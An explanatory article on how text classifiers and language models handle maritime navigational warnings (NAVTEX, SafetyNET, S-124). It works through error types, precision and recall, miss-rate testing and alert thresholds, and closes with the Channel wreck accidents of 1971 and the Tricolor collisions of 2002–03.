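# AI-assisted text analysis of maritime safety warnings: error rates, human review and the risks of automation

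## What maritime safety warnings are and where software reads them

Maritime safety information (MSI) consists of the navigational warnings, weather warnings, forecasts and other urgent safety messages that authorities ashore broadcast to ships. A navigational warning is a text about a new or changed hazard, such as a wreck, a failed light or an area of sea that a navy has closed for missile firings. It stays in force until its issuer cancels it or it expires. The texts are terse and full of coordinates and stock phrases because they travel over slow radio and satellite links to printers and small screens on the bridge.

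Authorities and companies have begun to use text classifiers and language models on these texts to sort the messages, extract facts, translate them and turn them into alerts. This software makes errors, and a ship may hit a wreck that its crew never learned about. The harm an error can do depends partly on the stage at which the software reads the warning.

### From the first report to the bridge

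Before the 1970s, some coastal states warned ships about hazards in their own waters, but they had no common language or standard way of coordinating. After the ship *Brandenburg* sank in the English Channel in January 1971, the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), through which states coordinate their charting, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began work on a worldwide service. The planners divided the oceans into sixteen areas, and five more for the Arctic followed in 2007. A named country coordinates navigational warnings in each of the 21 areas, which are called NAVAREAs and numbered with Roman numerals. National meteorological services issue the weather warnings, for which the same areas are called METAREAs.

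A light at Archer Point, on the north-east coast of Australia, is an example in IHO's *S-124 Training Manual for NAVAREA Coordinators*, a draft guide for the officials who write warnings. (S-124 is IHO's specification for navigational warnings as structured data, a possible successor to free text.) Suppose the master of a passing ship sees the light flashing irregularly and reports it by radio. The report goes to Australia's national coordinator, the authority that collates such reports and issues coastal warnings. The coordinator has to decide how widely to send the warning. A fault that matters only inside a harbour calls for a local warning, often issued by the port, while one that affects main shipping lanes calls for a NAVAREA warning. IHO puts Archer Point in the second class. The NAVAREA coordinator issues the warning, and Australia is also the coordinator for NAVAREA X. The UK Hydrographic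 Office (UKHO) likewise has both roles, for British coastal warnings and for the north-east Atlantic, according to its *Radio Navigation Warnings*. If a hazard lasts a long time, it is moved to a Notice to Mariners, a periodic official notice of changes to charts and nautical publications.

Ships near the coast receive the warning by NAVTEX, a medium-frequency radio service that prints messages automatically on board and has a range of about 250 nautical miles. The international stations all share one frequency, 518 kHz, so they take turns, each generally transmitting for ten minutes every four hours, according to GMDSS Testers' *NAVTEX System*, a trade guide. If a light fails just after the station's turn, the failure could therefore go unannounced for almost four hours. Message priorities are meant to shorten that wait. A station transmits a VITAL message on receipt if this does not interfere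 with another station. It sends an IMPORTANT message at the next available time and a ROUTINE message at its next scheduled turn.

Further out, ships rely on SafetyNET, the Inmarsat satellite service that broadcasts warnings to all ships in a chosen area. The coordinator submits the text to a ground station with a header of short codes, which the draft of IMO's *International SafetyNET Services Manual* (2019) sets out. For Archer Point, the header would be roughly: 1 for safety, the priority below urgency and distress; 31 for a warning to a whole NAVAREA; 10 for the number of the NAVAREA; a two-digit code for how often to repeat the message; and a closing 0. Coordinators can also address a circle or a rectangle on the map, which suits a local storm better than a whole ocean region. The World Meteorological Organization's list *Maritime safety information (MSI) publications* dates the current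 SafetyNET manual to November 2020, so details may differ from the draft. The list also includes a manual for SafetyCast, a second satellite service, which Iridium runs.

On the ship, the receiver compares the address with the ship's position and any areas the crew has programmed, and displays or prints the messages that match. The officer of the watch reads the message, checks the position it gives against the planned route and, if the light matters to the voyage, marks the chart.

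Up to that last step, no machine in the chain needs to interpret a sentence. The equipment routes messages by codes that people type, and people sometimes type the wrong ones. IMO reproduces a message in which a rescue centre asked for a lookout for a missing fishing boat with three people aboard, but used the code for weather and navigational warnings instead of the one for search and rescue. Another example is a distress alert with an urgency code. Its header displays two priorities at once, so some receivers on smaller vessels may fail to print it automatically. A SafetyNET receiver picks up coastal warnings only if somebody has set it for the right coastal area and subjects, wherever the ship is. A warning can therefore fail to reach the officer before any text software processes it, and software that relies on the header will repeat the header's mistakes. Software that reads the body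 of the message could in principle catch some of them, since the fishing-boat text, for example, is plainly about a search.

### The parts of a message

IHO divides a warning into eight standard elements. The Archer Point example leaves some of them empty.

| Element | Free text | S-124 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Series identifier | NAVAREA X 346/14 | Series NAVAREA X, number 346, year 14, country AU |
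| General area | AUSTRALIA NORTH EAST COAST | The same words |
| Locality | ARCHER POINT | The same words |
| Chart number | Blank | Blank |
| Key subject | LIGHT UNRELIABLE | Hazard type "aid to navigation", then "lights and fog signals"; reference "ARCHER POINT LIGHT"; text "UNRELIABLE" |
| Position | 15-35.6S 145-19.7E | The same figures, as a point |
| Amplifying remarks | None | None |
| Cancellation details | None | Blank |

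The position reads as 15 degrees 35.6 minutes south, 145 degrees 19.7 minutes east. The identifier marks warning 346 in the NAVAREA X series for 2014, and later messages refer to the warning by that number. The broadcast systems add their own numbers. A NAVTEX message opens with four characters. The first identifies the station, the second identifies the subject (A for navigational warnings, B for weather warnings), and the last two are a serial number. On SafetyNET, the ground station gives each submission a reference number, which receivers use to suppress repeats. If a provider submits the same text twice instead of asking for a repeat, the text gets two reference numbers and ships print it twice. IMO gives the example of a weather bulletin of about 4,800 characters that was printed twice this way. Software that counts or compares warnings needs to match them on the series number, because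 the broadcast systems' numbers identify only a broadcast.

The Archer Point warning has no cancellation line, so it stands until the coordinator withdraws it. A Brazilian example from the same IHO manual includes an end date. It concerns eight large unlit orange buoys within a mile of a point off the south coast, with exploration under way from 15 April to 15 May 2014, and closes with an instruction to cancel the message at "160300 UTC MAY 14". The six digits give the day, hour and minute, so the message lapses at 03:00 UTC on 16 May 2014. UKHO dates its web list in the same format, so "081712 UTC Feb 25" means 17:12 UTC on 8 February 2025, though a newcomer would probably read it as 25 February.

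Coordinators also broadcast in-force bulletins, which list the serial numbers of all warnings still valid in a series, so that ships can find out what they have missed. An officer who sees 346/14 on the list but has no copy of that warning knows to get one. The lists depend on cancellations having worked, and IMO requires every provider to check its broadcasts on its own receiver. A standard receiver displays a message only the first time it arrives, so the provider has to restart the receiver at intervals or use special software to find out whether a cancelled warning is still being broadcast.

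The IHO's own examples suggest that turning free text into fields takes judgment. The drafters ask whether "Australia" and "North East Coast" make one general area or two. They enter one for Archer Point but two for a buoy off Port Hedland, on the other side of the country. They put the name of the Archer Point light in the field for references, but the name of a light at Maputo in Mozambique in the field for names. In the Brazilian example, they enter midnight on 15 May as the end time and then remark that the cancellation comes three hours after the date range ends. That is true of midnight at the end of 15 May, but a program that took 00:00 on 15 May literally would treat the hazard as over a full day early. The manual is a draft and these inconsistencies don't discredit the format, but anyone who wants to score software on this work has to settle the right answers first.

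### Languages of broadcast

International SafetyNET and international NAVTEX on 518 kHz broadcast only in English. A country may repeat its warnings in its own language over a national SafetyNET service, or over national NAVTEX on other frequencies, mainly 490 kHz. Local warnings are outside the worldwide service. A coordinator may have to translate a report from Portuguese or Japanese into English before issuing it, and a fishing crew with little English may want the English broadcast translated into their own language.

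### What the software does, and how

Developers use software for four tasks with these texts. Classification assigns a message to a category, such as "failed light" or "relevant to this voyage". Information extraction turns free text into named fields such as hazard, position, start time and end time, as in the table above. Translation puts the message into another language. Summarising or alerting gives a particular reader a shorter or more prominent version, such as a line on a route display saying that the Archer Point light is unreliable. Even classification involves judgement. The IHO classes the Brazilian message primarily as a hazardous area and only secondarily as a matter of buoys, because the exploration is what a ship has to avoid.

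The oldest kind of system is the keyword rule. A programmer lists words and patterns for the program to find. For example, the program puts any message containing UNLIT, UNRELIABLE or INOPERATIVE in the category of failed aids to navigation, and treats any string of the form 15-35.6S as a latitude. The rule gives the same result every time, and anybody can inspect it. It would handle Archer Point correctly, but it would also file the Brazilian message under failed lights, because it cannot distinguish buoys that are unlit by design from lights that have failed. A pattern that expects one decimal place would fail on the position of a North Sea wreck in the same manual, 53-26.02N. For alerts, a rule can fill a template with the extracted details. Translation by rule works only for phrases fixed enough to be covered by a table of equivalents.

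A trained classifier gets its rules from examples. People label a few thousand old warnings by category, and a training program adjusts numerical weights until the classifier's output matches the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest version, each word has a weight, the program adds up the weights to get a score s, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score to a probability. Take some invented weights for the category "failed light": LIGHT 1.5, UNRELIABLE 2.0, UNLIT 2.0, BUOYS −0.5, ESTABLISHED −2.5, and a starting value of −1.0. The Archer Point warning scores 2.5, which gives a probability of 92%. The Brazilian buoy warning scores −2.0, which gives 12%, because the negative weight on ESTABLISHED prevents the error that the keyword rule made. The operator then picks a threshold above which the system raises an alert, and can send middling scores to a person, which is called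 abstention. To do extraction, a related type of model labels each word in turn ("this is a position", "this is an end time"). A classifier cannot write a translation or a summary, and it will tend to do badly on hazards that were rare in its training examples, which may be the ones that matter most.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, perhaps with an example or two, and adds the warning. The model then generates the answer, which may be a category, a filled-in set of fields, a French version or a one-line alert. One model can do all four tasks without labelled warnings, and it may cope with phrasings that no programmer foresaw. But its output is also free text, and nothing in the procedure confines it to the contents of the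 message. The model can supply a plausible chart number where the original has a blank, or change "unreliable" to "unlit". An unreliable light may still be lit but showing the wrong rhythm, and an officer could mistake it for another light. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, depending on the settings. Developers often combine the methods, for instance by using a language model to extract the fields and a fixed rule to check that the latitude appears, digit for digit, in the original.

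### Three places to put it

Coordinators ashore can use software before a warning is published. The software might draft the Archer Point text from the master's report, translate it, propose the header codes or fill in the S-124 fields. An error missed at this stage goes out to every ship in the area in an official warning, and no correct version exists elsewhere to check it against. However, the coordinator's staff know the coast, have the original report and can telephone the lighthouse authority.

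Other systems process warnings ashore after they have been broadcast. A shipping company, a chart supplier or an analyst collects published warnings, often from the web, and turns them into maps, route checks or databases. Ships still receive the official broadcast, so errors in this software matter mainly to the extent that people rely on its output instead. The source may also be out of date, in which case software that reads it correctly will still give outdated results. UKHO warns that it cannot always add and cancel warnings on its website in real time, and that the list is no substitute for the NAVTEX and satellite broadcasts, which masters are still legally required to monitor.

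The third place is on board, between the receiver and the officer. Software here might sort messages by relevance, translate them or hide those that seem not to concern the voyage. An error affects one ship, but the officer, who may be alone and at night, is the last person who could notice it. Ranking messages is much safer than hiding them, since the officer can still scroll down. SafetyNET receivers let the crew switch off some optional subjects, but not distress alerts, weather warnings or navigational warnings addressed to an area that the ship is in. An extra program that hid such a message after reception would undo this protection without breaking any rule of the receiver's design.

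### Counting errors

A miss is a relevant warning, or a relevant fact in one, that the system fails to pass on. A false alarm is an unwarranted alert. Suppose a ship receives 200 warnings on a passage and 20 of them affect its route. The software raises 24 alerts, of which 18 are correct, so it has made 2 misses and 6 false alarms. Recall is the share of relevant items that the system finds, here 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the miss rate is the remaining 10%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 18 out of 24, or 75%.

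Raising one of the two measures usually lowers the other. If the operator lowers the threshold until the software raises 60 alerts and catches all 20 relevant warnings, recall rises to 100%, but precision drops to 33% and the officer has 40 false alarms to read through. Overall accuracy, the share of all 200 decisions that are right, is less useful here because a program that never raised an alert would score 90%, compared with 96% for the first setting.

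In extraction, misses and false alarms are counted for each fact, and one error can count as both. IHO's manual contains what looks like an accidental example. The free text of a warning about a wreck off Paita in Peru is numbered 95/14, but the S-124 version beside it is numbered 110, which is the number of a North Sea wreck warning on the page before. The missing 95 counts as a miss, and the 110 in its place counts as a false alarm. A navigator who searched the structured data for 95 would not find the warning, although every other detail of the wreck is there.

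## How a warning can be misread, and what an error rate means

The Paita warning contains a worse mistake than its number. IHO's free text and S-124 version both give the wreck's latitude as 05-04.8N, although all of Peru is south of the equator. The wrong letter moves the wreck about 610 nautical miles, into the open Pacific south of Panama. Software that copied the latitude perfectly would reproduce the mistake, and a display that shows only nearby warnings would not alert a ship approaching Paita. Anybody who reads PERU beside the latitude can see that something is wrong, but many other errors are harder to see. How visible an error is matters about as much as how often it happens, because an officer can recover from a visible error by going back to the original text.

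### Errors within a message

The Archer Point light is at 15-35.6S 145-19.7E, in degrees and minutes. A program written for decimal degrees might read this as 15.356 south, 145.197 east. The correct decimal values are 15.593 (15 + 35.6/60) and 145.328 (145 + 19.7/60). The latitude is off by 0.237 degrees, and a degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles, so the program would place the light 14.2 nautical miles too far north. The longitude is off by 0.131 degrees, and a degree of longitude at this latitude is 60 × cos 15.6°, or about 57.8 nautical miles, so the light would also be 7.6 nautical miles too far west. The total error is about 16 nautical miles.

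The wrong position has the same digits in the same order as the right one, so a check that compares digits and ignores punctuation would pass it. It is also close enough to Archer Point to look reasonable on a small-scale map. Ships passing the light may get no alert, and ships 16 miles away may get an unnecessary one.

The size of the error depends on the minutes. Each minute of latitude adds 0.4 miles, so the same mistake would move the Paita wreck by only about 3 miles, but a buoy in the Gulf of Aqaba at 27-59.4N 034-29.1E by about 26. Someone who tested the program on a few positions just past a whole degree might not notice anything wrong. A program could also read the last digit as seconds, so that 35.6 minutes becomes 35 minutes 6 seconds. That would move Archer Point by about three-quarters of a mile. People are unlikely to notice an error of that size on a map, but if the position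 is that of a wreck beside a channel, it could be enough to put a ship on top of the wreck.

Software can catch an error in a light's position by comparing it with the official list of lights. An IHO document suggests linking warnings to the authorities' databases of lights and buoys, which would make the comparison easy. This check can't be used for a newly discovered wreck, because it is not in any database.

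Times can be misread in a similar way. The Brazilian buoy warning lapses at 03:00 UTC on 16 May, presumably because that is midnight in Brazil at the end of the last day of work. Confusing local time with UTC can be dangerous. Suppose a navy closes an area for missile firings from 2200 to 0400 UTC. On a ship whose clocks are ten hours ahead of UTC, the firings last from 0800 to 1400. If the software drops the letters UTC, the figures will still look like ordinary times, and an officer who doesn't notice the omission may take them as ship's time. The area will then seem clear from 0400, and the ship may enter it during the firings.

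Wrong classification mostly harms people who filter warnings by category. In the Gulf of Aqaba warning, the buoy is in place and only its racon, a radar beacon that makes it stand out on a ship's radar screen, has failed. An officer who is told that the buoy is missing will be puzzled to find it there. Reporting a missing buoy as one with a failed racon is worse, because an officer may then look for a buoy that is missing.

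Structured data doesn't remove this problem. In the S-124 version of the Brazilian warning, the drafters spelled the second hazard type "bouys", so a search for "buoys" in that field would fail. They also gave Pakistan, which coordinates NAVAREA IX, the country code PA, and South Africa the code SA, which the standard ISO list assigns to Panama and Saudi Arabia. A program that used that list to sort warnings by country would file a Red Sea hazard under Panama. Anyone who opened the message would notice the error, but an officer who had filtered for Egypt or Pakistan wouldn't see it.

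Many warnings depend on a single negative word, such as UNLIT, INOPERATIVE or MISSING, and a summary that omits it can mean the opposite of the original. A warning from the Sea of Okhotsk reports that an isolated danger buoy, which stands directly over a rock or wreck, is missing. The drafters use this example to demonstrate a map label, and they enter "isolated danger buoy" at the position where the buoy used to be. The warning's text field does include the word "missing", and the map would also carry a symbol to show that a warning exists. But the label looks entirely normal, so an officer who only glanced at the map would think a buoy still marked the danger, which would put any ship relying on it at risk.

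The drafters' entry for the lightbuoy off Port Hedland is fragile for the same reason. They put the buoy's name in its own field, so the warning's text is the single word "established". If software lost that word, the remaining name and position could equally describe a new buoy, a missing one or an unlit one.

Software can also mix up several objects in one message. A warning for Liverpool Bay lists three new lightbuoys around a wind farm under construction, two west cardinal and one south cardinal. Ships should pass to the west of a west cardinal buoy and to the south of a south cardinal. The southern buoy is about 2.5 miles from the northernmost one, and if the program swapped their positions, a ship that followed the labels could end up inside the construction area. The officer may notice the error if the buoys are in sight, but perhaps not in fog. The same kind of mistake is possible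 on a smaller scale with the Paita warning, which gives the position of the wreck and places the emergency buoy a quarter of a mile south of it. A program that assigned the position to the buoy would make the wreck appear to be somewhere else.

The opposite error is to add information that is not in the warning. One North Sea warning describes a wreck marked by five lightbuoys but gives only the wreck's position. The IHO's drafters note that they cannot encode the buoys in detail without their positions, so they leave that information in the text. A language model given five empty position fields might fill them with plausible but invented positions around the wreck.

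Even people who know the subject add details. In a warning about a tug standing by a wreck off Brazil, the drafters changed "wreck" to "located wreck" in the structured version. Elsewhere, the manual distinguishes a located wreck from one "reported in vicinity" of a position, as off Sfax in Tunisia. A ship should give a reported wreck more room. Calling a reported wreck "located" makes its position look more certain than it is, and the officer can discover this only by reading the original warning.

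### Messages that vanish or outlive the hazard

If the software misses a cancellation, an old hazard stays on the display. This usually causes clutter and perhaps an unnecessary detour, and anyone who compares the display with the in-force bulletin can spot the error. Cancelling the wrong message is much more dangerous, because it removes a real hazard from the display.

A program that matches warnings by number alone could easily cancel the wrong one. The IHO manual contains two warnings numbered 23/14. The one in NAVAREA I concerns a broken fog signal on a North Sea gas platform, and the one in NAVAREA V concerns the unlit buoys off Brazil. A program that ignored the series name would delete both when the North Sea coordinator cancelled the fog-signal warning. A program that required an exact match on the series name could miss a valid cancellation. The drafters typed "NAVAREAV", without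 a space, in the structured version of the Brazilian warning, so the program would not match it to a cancellation for "NAVAREA V 23/14".

Radio transmission can damage a warning's text before any software reads it. A NAVTEX receiver prints an asterisk for each character it could not read, and normally accepts a message if no more than 4% of its characters are bad. If a receiver lost 4% of characters at random, a 17-character position such as Archer Point's (not counting the space) would arrive intact only about half the time (0.96^17 = 0.50). Interference tends to come in bursts, so more positions would survive, but the damaged ones would each lose more characters. An officer who sees 15-*5.6S knows that a digit is missing, but a language model told to tidy up the text may fill it in and leave no sign of the damage. The next broadcast may not help, because a receiver that has accepted a message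 suppresses repeats of it for 60 to 72 hours.

A program may discard a whole message because of a small irregularity. Several positions in the IHO manual contain a stray space, as in "043- 08.3W", and a pattern that doesn't allow for the space finds no position. If the program still displays the warning with the position left blank, the officer can look it up. If it is written to skip every message without a position, a ship heading for the hazard gets no warning and nobody on board sees an error. The in-force bulletin would still list the warning's number, but someone would have to compare the bulletin with the display to notice the omission.

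A list of warnings that is current when downloaded can be out of date by the time it reaches a ship's bridge. Suppose a shipping company downloads the warnings at 06:00 and sends all its ships a map at noon. The map omits a wreck that a coordinator announced at 07:00 and still shows a light as broken although engineers repaired it at 08:00. The time printed on the map will often be noon, when the program drew it, but the officer needs to know when the warnings were downloaded.

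If the feed stops, the display looks just as it would on a quiet day. People ashore can detect this more easily than people on board. Inmarsat's *Three years of maritime distress data and weather insights* reports 106,975 safety broadcasts in 2025, or about 12 an hour worldwide, so a worldwide feed that delivers nothing for an hour has almost certainly failed. A single ship, however, might receive only five relevant messages a day. If they arrive at random, the chance of receiving none in a given six-hour period is e^(−1.25), or 29%, so an alarm that sounded after six quiet hours would often sound when the feed was working. A better check is for the sender to transmit a regular signal even when it has no news, so that a missing signal indicates a fault.

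All these errors start from a genuine warning. However, *Cyber Pirates Ahoy! An Analysis of Cybersecurity Challenges in the Shipping Industry* (Grispos and Mahoney, 2022) points out that NAVTEX messages have no inherent security, so software would process a false message like a genuine one.

### A rare class in a year of broadcasts

Inmarsat analysed 106,975 broadcasts, of which 2.6% (about 2,781) were urgent and the rest (about 104,194) were routine. The sender codes the priority in the message header, so finding the urgent ones doesn't require a language model. The example here uses urgency to represent any rare class that does require reading the text, such as "threatens this ship's route". The rates below are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic clear.

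A program that called every message routine would be 97.4% accurate but would miss all 2,781 urgent ones. A classifier with 99% recall and false alarms on 2% of routine messages would miss about 28 urgent messages and raise about 2,100 false alarms.

| | Urgent | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2,753 | 2,084 | 4,837 |
| No alert | 28 | 102,110 | 102,138 |
| Total | 2,781 | 104,194 | 106,975 |

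The classifier misses 28 urgent messages. Of its 4,837 alerts, 2,753 are correct, so its precision is about 57% and more than two in five alerts are false. Its accuracy is 98.0%, barely higher than that of a program that never raises an alert.

Precision is low because routine messages are so numerous. If p is the share of urgent messages, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate among routine messages, then

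precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is small, the false-alarm rate f affects precision far more than recall r does. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would leave precision at 57%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 93%.

Precision is even lower when the class is rarer. By Inmarsat's count, 84.6% of the urgent messages relate to weather, which leaves about 430 on other subjects. A classifier for these alone, with the same 99% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of about 17%, or roughly five false alarms for each correct alert. Warnings of hazards to one ship on one passage may be rarer still among the messages the software reads.

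Average recall can hide a similar problem. Tropical cyclones account for more than 99% of urgent weather broadcasts and about 84% of all urgent broadcasts. A rule that recognised only cyclones would therefore have a recall of about 84% but miss nearly every other urgent message. On a year's data, a developer could raise overall recall considerably by improving the detection of cyclones, probably the easiest hazard to recognise, while the system still missed everything else. Recall therefore needs to be reported separately for each type of hazard.

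Misses are also hard to find by spot checks. In the table, about one in 3,650 messages without an alert is urgent. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these messages at random would have a 76% chance of finding no misses. Even a careful reviewer could therefore conclude that the system misses nothing, although it missed 28 urgent messages that year.

### Small errors add up across fields

Developers often report accuracy per field, but a navigator needs the whole message to be right. Suppose the software extracts six fields (hazard, latitude, longitude, start time, end time and series number), each with 99% accuracy, and the errors are independent. The chance that all six are correct is 0.99^6, or 94.1%, so about 6% of messages would contain at least one error. At the scale of Inmarsat's broadcasts, that would be about 6,260 messages a year. To reduce the share of messages with errors to 1%, each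 field would have to be right 99.83% of the time.

Independence is a rough assumption, because errors may well cluster, for instance when a badly garbled message spoils several fields at once. If every error fell on the same messages, only 1% of messages would be affected. With six fields at 99% accuracy, the share of messages with an error therefore lies between 1% and 6%, and a developer can find the actual figure only by scoring whole messages. The share can be higher for long warnings, which have more fields. The Liverpool Bay warning has three positions, and with 12 fields instead of six, the share under independence rises to 11%.

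A count of wrong messages still gives all errors equal weight. A misspelled locality and a missing hemisphere letter each add one to the count, but only the missing letter could lead a ship onto a wreck. It makes sense to weight errors in each field by the harm they can cause, or at least to publish the error rate for positions separately.

### What a test without a miss can show

Suppose a company tests its software on 100 urgent messages and finds no misses. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is m, the chance of n messages in a row without a miss is (1 − m)^n. Statisticians usually ask for the largest m at which this chance is still at least 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m for small m, the answer is roughly

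m = 3/n.

By the rule of three, after 100 messages without a miss, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, more than the 2,781 sent in all of 2025. With one miss, it needs about 4,750. Only about 430 of the year's urgent messages were not about weather, so even with no misses among them, the company could conclude only that the miss rate for such messages is below 0.7%.

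A good system may easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 messages without a miss. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a system far better than the standard or a much larger test that allows for a few misses.

The rule also relies on several conditions that maritime warnings don't fit well. The messages have to be independent, but senders repeat a warning for as long as it matters. If Inmarsat's count includes repeats, the 2,781 urgent broadcasts could contain far fewer different texts, and software that reads a text correctly once will probably do so again. The test messages also have to resemble future ones. Messages from a year with few volcanic eruptions would be a poor test of how the software handles warnings about the next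 eruption.

The labels used to test the software must be reliable too. If people have mislabelled one message in 200, even perfect software will appear to make errors at about that rate, and a test using those labels cannot confirm a miss rate of 0.1%. Even the priority code, which seems clear-cut, may be unreliable as a label, since IMO's SafetyNET manual covers it under the heading of improper use.

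Developers can enlarge the test set with old or invented warnings. Old warnings help if hazards and wording have changed little. Invented warnings are useful for finding faults, such as a failure to handle a stray space, but the miss rate on them applies to real broadcasts only if they are as difficult to read as real ones. If a program uses a fixed rule, a programmer can sometimes prove that it will read every string of a certain form correctly, instead of estimating an error rate. Such a proof is generally not available for a language model's answer to a new sentence.

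### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability of relevance that a classifier gives a message, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. If it raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. The classifier in the earlier example, which used invented weights, gave the Brazilian buoy warning a 12% chance of being about a failed light. That warning would raise an alert at a threshold of 1%, which is the right result if the operator would accept 99 false alarms to avoid one miss.

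The cost of a miss depends on the ship. Suppose a ship will pass close to an unreliable light at night, and that without the warning it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost $50 million. A miss then costs $5,000 on average. If a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the officer's time, worth perhaps $5, the threshold is 0.1%. For another ship, 40 miles out to sea, the chance of an accident might be 1 in 10 million. The average cost of a miss falls to $5 and the threshold rises to 50%. These figures are invented, but it would be hard to find realistic ones that gave both ships the same threshold.

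The danger a hazard poses to a ship depends on the ship's size and work as well as its distance from the hazard. A wreck 15 metres down is a danger to a loaded tanker that draws 20 metres, but a small yacht can sail over it. A trawler could pass well above the wreck and still lose its nets on it. Unlit buoys are harder to avoid at night, and hitting one would hole a small boat, while a big ship may damage the buoy. A single threshold for a fleet or a whole sea area will therefore be too high for some ships and too low for others.

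False alarms may do more harm than they appear to. Reading a message takes a minute, but a detour of 16 miles at 12 knots takes an hour and twenty minutes, and a detour around a hazard that isn't there could take the ship closer to one that is. The harm also grows with the number of alerts, because an officer who has dismissed 40 of them may dismiss the next one too. The simple formula treats each alert separately, so a threshold set with it can produce more alerts than anyone will read.

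The same reasoning shows when the system should abstain and refer a message to a person. If a check carries a penalty of C_R and the person is always right, the system should stay silent when p is below C_R/C_M, raise an alert when p is above 1 − C_R/C_F, and refer everything in between. With penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss and 0.5 for a check, the person would receive every message with p between about 0.5% and 50%. That could be a lot of messages, and referral becomes less favourable if the person is sometimes wrong.

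This works only if the probabilities are accurate. About one in a hundred of the messages that the classifier rates at 1% should turn out to be relevant. That is hard to verify for low thresholds, because so few messages with such low probabilities are relevant. A language model may not give the operator a usable probability at all. It can write "99% confident" after an answer, but that figure is more generated text, and an operator would have to compare such figures with the outcomes of many real warnings before basing a threshold on them. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a program that has put Archer Point 16 miles from its true position will judge the light's relevance to the route from the wrong place.

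## Accidents in which a warning was missed, late or not acted on

Ships ran into hazards despite warnings long before anyone used software to analyse those warnings. One was the *Brandenburg*, whose loss in 1971 led to the worldwide warning service. In some of these accidents the crew never took in the warning, but in others they had it and carried on, and better text analysis would probably have changed little in those cases.

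### The Channel wrecks of 1971

On 11 January 1971, the Peruvian freighter *Paracas* collided with the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* in thick fog off Dover. The tanker exploded and broke in two, and eight of its crew died. British authorities marked the place with three green lights, one above the other, according to *Texaco Caribbean*, an account by Cedre, a French centre for marine pollution. The coastguard also issued a radio warning. At 7:30 the next morning, the German freighter *Brandenburg* hit the tanker's stern section and sank in about two minutes.

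According to *50 years ago* (2021), an account by the ship's owner, Hapag-Lloyd, the radio operator did not heed the warning, possibly because he was listening to a Dutch weather report. He died in the sinking, so nobody could ask him why. Hapag-Lloyd puts the number of dead at 20, but HM Coastguard's *The three channel disasters that gave rise to modern Vessel Traffic Services* puts it at 21, which fits a crew of 32 with 11 survivors.

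The lights could also have warned the officers. A newspaper report, *Channel safety summit*, describes the inquest at Folkestone, where the coroner ruled that a wrong decision by the *Brandenburg*'s officers had led to the collision. He singled out the first officer's interpretation of the warning lights. If he was right, the officers saw the lights but misunderstood them, and could have learned what they meant from the radio warning.

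People still disagree about how well the wreck was marked. Hapag-Lloyd thinks the authorities had not done enough to warn other ships, and HM Coastguard lists poor wreck-marking among the faults an inquiry found. But a source quoted in Kent County Council's *Maritime record TR 32 SW 1* describes the wreck as well buoyed and lit, and adds that several other ships steamed through at full speed, missing it by yards.

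The authorities then added a lightship and five light buoys. Coast radio stations at Niton and North Foreland broadcast warnings every day, in Morse and by voice. On the evening of 27 February, the Greek ship *Niki*, bound from Dunkirk to Alexandria, sank at the same spot, apparently after hitting one of the two wrecks. All 22 people aboard died. Two days later, the minister responsible, Anthony Grant, told Parliament that the accident "should therefore not have occurred", and that other vessels had been ignoring the signals completely (Hansard, 1971).

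HM Coastguard likewise writes that the *Niki* ignored the warnings. That may be true, but it is hard to know because there were no survivors. The crew could have missed the broadcasts, heard them and plotted the position wrongly, or known about the wrecks and misjudged the current, each of which is a different problem for someone designing a warning system.

Parts of the later warning service would have helped a radio operator in the *Brandenburg*'s position. *Towards a Coordinated International Radio Navigational Warnings System* (Schumann, 1977) describes a schedule for the North Sea and the Channel, in force from April 1975, under which each coast station broadcast its warnings every four hours. A station with no warnings had to say so. For long-range broadcasts, *The Worldwide Navigational Warning Service* (Ayers and Lyall, 1981) reports a recommendation to schedule navigational warnings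 just after the weather. An operator would then no longer have to choose between the two. Both measures concern reception, and the wording of a warning matters only if the warning is received.

### The *Tricolor*, 2002–03

Thirty years later, ships again hit a wreck that authorities had already warned about. The car carrier *Tricolor* sank in the approaches to the Dover Strait on 14 December 2002 after colliding with the container ship *Kariba* in fog. The cargo ship *Nicola* hit the wreck on 16 December and the tanker *Vicky* hit it on 1 January 2003, according to *Collision between the car carrier Tricolor and the container vessel Kariba*, a supplementary report by the French marine accident investigator BEAmer.

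The *Nicola*'s owner said that there had been no visible markers and that the wreck lay about three miles west of the position the French authorities had given, BBC News reported. The authorities replied that two buoys had marked the wreck and that radio warnings had gone out. If the owner was right about the position, an officer who carefully plotted the warning would have avoided the wrong area.

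The broadcasts are much harder to blame for the *Vicky*'s collision. After the second collision, the authorities sent two patrol boats and revised the whole marking system. On 20 December they placed four light buoys 600 metres from the wreck, one with a racon, and they added more in the following days, according to Cedre's *Tricolor Kariba*. Dawn's *Navigating through deadly waters* reported that radio stations repeated the warning every half hour. The *Vicky*, loaded with fuel, still hit the wreck at 7:20 in the evening.

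A French coastguard officer told BBC News that the *Vicky* seemed not to have been informed of the wreck, but a French naval officer said in the same report that the warning had gone out by radio and in writing. A spokesman for the French maritime authorities said that the ship had been in contact with the patrol ship *Flamand* just before the collision and that he did not know why the *Vicky* kept going (BBC News). These statements date from the first days after the collision, and some came from people whose own work was in question, but they make it unlikely that a single unread message was the cause.

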